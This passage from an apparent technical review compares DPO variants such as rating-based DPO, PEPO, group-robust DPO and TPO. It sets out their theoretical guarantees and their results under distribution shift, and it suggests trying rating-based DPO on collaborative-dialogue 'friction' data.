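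The method's advantage depends on choosing $\beta_1$ sensibly. When Viano and colleagues swapped the ratings within up to 30% of the pairs, performance barely changed at $\beta_1 = 1/10$ but deteriorated quickly at $\beta_1 = 1/40$. They also developed a version that can use pairs with no rating, because it adds a separate squared-error term for ratings to the DPO loss. This version still did better than DPO when only half of the data had ratings.

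The main version's error bound is guaranteed to be no worse than DPO's when $\beta_1$ is set correctly, and smaller when the ratings are also accurate. The correct value depends on how accurate the ratings are, which is unknown, so in practice developers have to tune it. The bound still depends on how well the data cover every policy the model could learn. Adding a chi-squared penalty would remove that dependence under the same assumption about the source of the answers, but Viano and colleagues found that it could make training numerically unstable.

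### What the tests cover

The table separates what each guarantee assumes from what the experiments measured.

| Method | Main condition of the guarantee | Shift tested | Measured result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | Linear model; any answer can be sampled | Held-out prompts from the same collection | Beat DPO on 58.6% of prompts after two rounds | Single-turn chat |
| Chi-squared | Recorded answers come from the reference model | New chat prompts | Beat its starting models, but less often than PEPO did | Single-turn chat |
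| PEPO | Finite list of prompts and answers | New chat prompts | Levelled off where DPO declined | Single-turn chat |
| Group-robust DPO | Log-linear policy; known groups | Differences between groups | Better for the worst groups than non-robust training | Opinion data |
| TPO | Log-linear policy | Mix of groups, wording and preferences | 2.7 points above DPO on average and 3.5 in the worst group, under all three shifts | Texts labelled by emotion |
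| Reward distillation | Accurate ratings | New chat prompts | Less effective than rating-based DPO | Single-turn chat |
| Rating-based DPO | Well-chosen weight for the ratings | New chat prompts; corrupted ratings | Best method in three of six comparisons | Single-turn chat |

The shifts in these tests are mild compared with a move from the card puzzle to the blocks. Replacing a word with its synonym leaves the problem unchanged, and new chat prompts are still requests from one user who states what they want. None of the tests involved replies that changed what a group said next. The gains are reasons to try these methods on collaborative dialogue, but they do not show how large the benefit would be.

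Rating-based DPO would be the easiest to try on the friction data, because GPT-4o has already scored both interventions in every pair. Some of those scores are doubtful, so a large $\beta_1$ would be a sensible starting value.
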